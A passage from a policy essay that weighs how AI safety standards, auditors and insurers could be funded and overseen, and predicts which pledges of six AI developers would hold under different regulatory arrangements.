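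Hassabis's version would exempt models below the frontier, which should spare most small companies the cost. But companies just below the threshold would have it set by their strongest competitors. An agreement among rivals to slow down could also violate antitrust law unless the government authorized and supervised it, so public oversight is useful to the companies as well as to their critics.

The Council on Foreign Relations paper proposes a compromise that would separate three tasks, which are defining "safe," building testing equipment and evaluating models. Companies could pay for the shared equipment, but only money from outside the industry could pay for the standards. The paper compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid credit-rating agencies before 2008.

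This division is sensible, but the Gujarat experiment, which paid auditors from a common fund, suggests that who controls the money may matter more than where it comes from. A compulsory levy on developers, collected by a separate body as the British advertising levy is, might protect the standards almost as well and would be easier to finance.

Insurance could supply the missing penalty. Developers could own an insurer together, as the nuclear utilities do, and pay higher premiums if inspectors gave them poor grades. The insurer would have a direct interest in finding problems. But it would have few past losses to base its prices on, and no mutual insurer owned by six companies could cover a worldwide catastrophe. The utilities' insurer also took no visible action at Peach Bottom before the regulator closed the plant.

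In another design, the government would license several private regulators and developers would choose among them. Competition could keep costs down, but developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to be ready to withdraw licenses.

### Which promises would probably hold

Under the arrangements in place in December 2026, all or nearly all six signers of the accord will probably hire an auditor and form a monitoring team on time, because these steps cost little and the White House has published the dates. Large developers will probably also publish their frameworks and report most serious incidents, since state laws require it. A promise to hold back a valuable model is likely to last for weeks if a competitor is close behind, but much less likely to last for months. A company under that pressure will more often rewrite the promise than openly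 break it.

If the Standards Authority starts work without government oversight, its members will probably adopt common test methods and share information about attacks, because each benefits. They are unlikely to punish one another. If the Authority published a finding against Google, OpenAI or Anthropic within its first two years, that would be good evidence that this prediction is wrong. A joint slowdown would probably end soon after Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer caught up.

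Federal oversight would change this if the body could keep an untested model off the American market. Even companies that dislike testing before release would then probably do it, and a slowdown among American developers would become feasible. The main dangers are rules that favor the largest companies and a regulator that, like the SEC with Nasdaq, leaves the industry alone for too long. Open-weight models from abroad would still be a gap in oversight.

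AI developers would be least likely to honor their pledges if Congress replaced the state laws with voluntary standards. Companies would probably keep publishing frameworks, since investors and customers now expect them, but the thresholds would become vaguer and the safety reports would come later. If Congress instead kept the state laws in force until a federal regulator had begun inspecting companies, and assigned the auditors itself, there would be a fair chance that companies would keep even some of their expensive promises when competition was close.
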